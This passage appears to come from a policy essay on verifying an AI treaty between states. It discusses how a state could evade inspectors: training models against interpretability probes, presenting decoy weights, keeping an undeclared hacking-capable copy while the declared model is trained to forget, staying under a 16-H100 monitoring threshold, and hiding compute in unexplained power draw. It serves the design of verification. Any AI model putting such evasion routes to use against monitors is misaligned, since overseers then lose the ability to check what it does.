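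State A can make this training harder by not revealing which layers and probes it will use, though State B can train against many probes at once. State A can also ask the facility to train a copy of the model briefly on hacking tasks, to see whether a hidden skill returns quickly. This test would provide evidence of the model's abilities without relying on a probe. It would still require the authentic weights, because testing a decoy would reveal only the decoy's abilities.

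### The model that State B never declared

Tests of the declared model's activations cannot detect a second model kept elsewhere, so passing them should not change the inspectors' estimate of whether State B has one.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the main system for verifying non-proliferation, especially before the 1990s, focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every case, though, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Later systems, including those for the INF and START treaties, had no known major failures and detected the few serious attempts to violate the treaties.

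That record is only partly encouraging for AI, because a secret model can be much easier to make than a secret weapon. State B might train one model, keep a copy for its hackers, and then train the declared version to forget how to write attack code. Both would come from the same large training run, which State B could report honestly, so inspectors who accounted for the computing power used in training would find no second run of that size.

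Using the secret copy also takes little hardware. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored group could hold a 1-terabyte model. The drafters chose the memory limit to prevent secret training spread over many small groups of chips, and it does much less to prevent secret use of a finished model. Baker and colleagues' proposals likewise cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

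Power measurements can put a loose upper limit on hidden work inside a known data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) estimates how much computation could hide in electricity use that the declared work does not explain. For 8-bit arithmetic, it assumes that hidden work uses at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. The extra energy measured on two kinds of transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, was 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. If the verifier can justify assuming that hidden work resembles those blocks, each unexplained joule could account for only about a fifth as many operations as the 0.51 figure implies.

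If 10 kilowatts go unexplained at a 100-megawatt site, that is 0.01% of its power. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, the paper's figure for the measured blocks, it is enough for about $4\times10^{15}$ operations a second. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token needs roughly 100 billion operations per token, so the hidden work could reach about 40,000 tokens a second, or 3.4 billion a day. Memory and other limits would lower the real figure, but a team of hackers could do a great deal with a small part of it.

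Meters and cable taps would not help if the secret copy ran in a building that State A did not know about. Baker and colleagues include three approaches that do not depend on instruments, namely whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Training a frontier model involves many people, but a few could copy the finished weights and run them on 16 chips.
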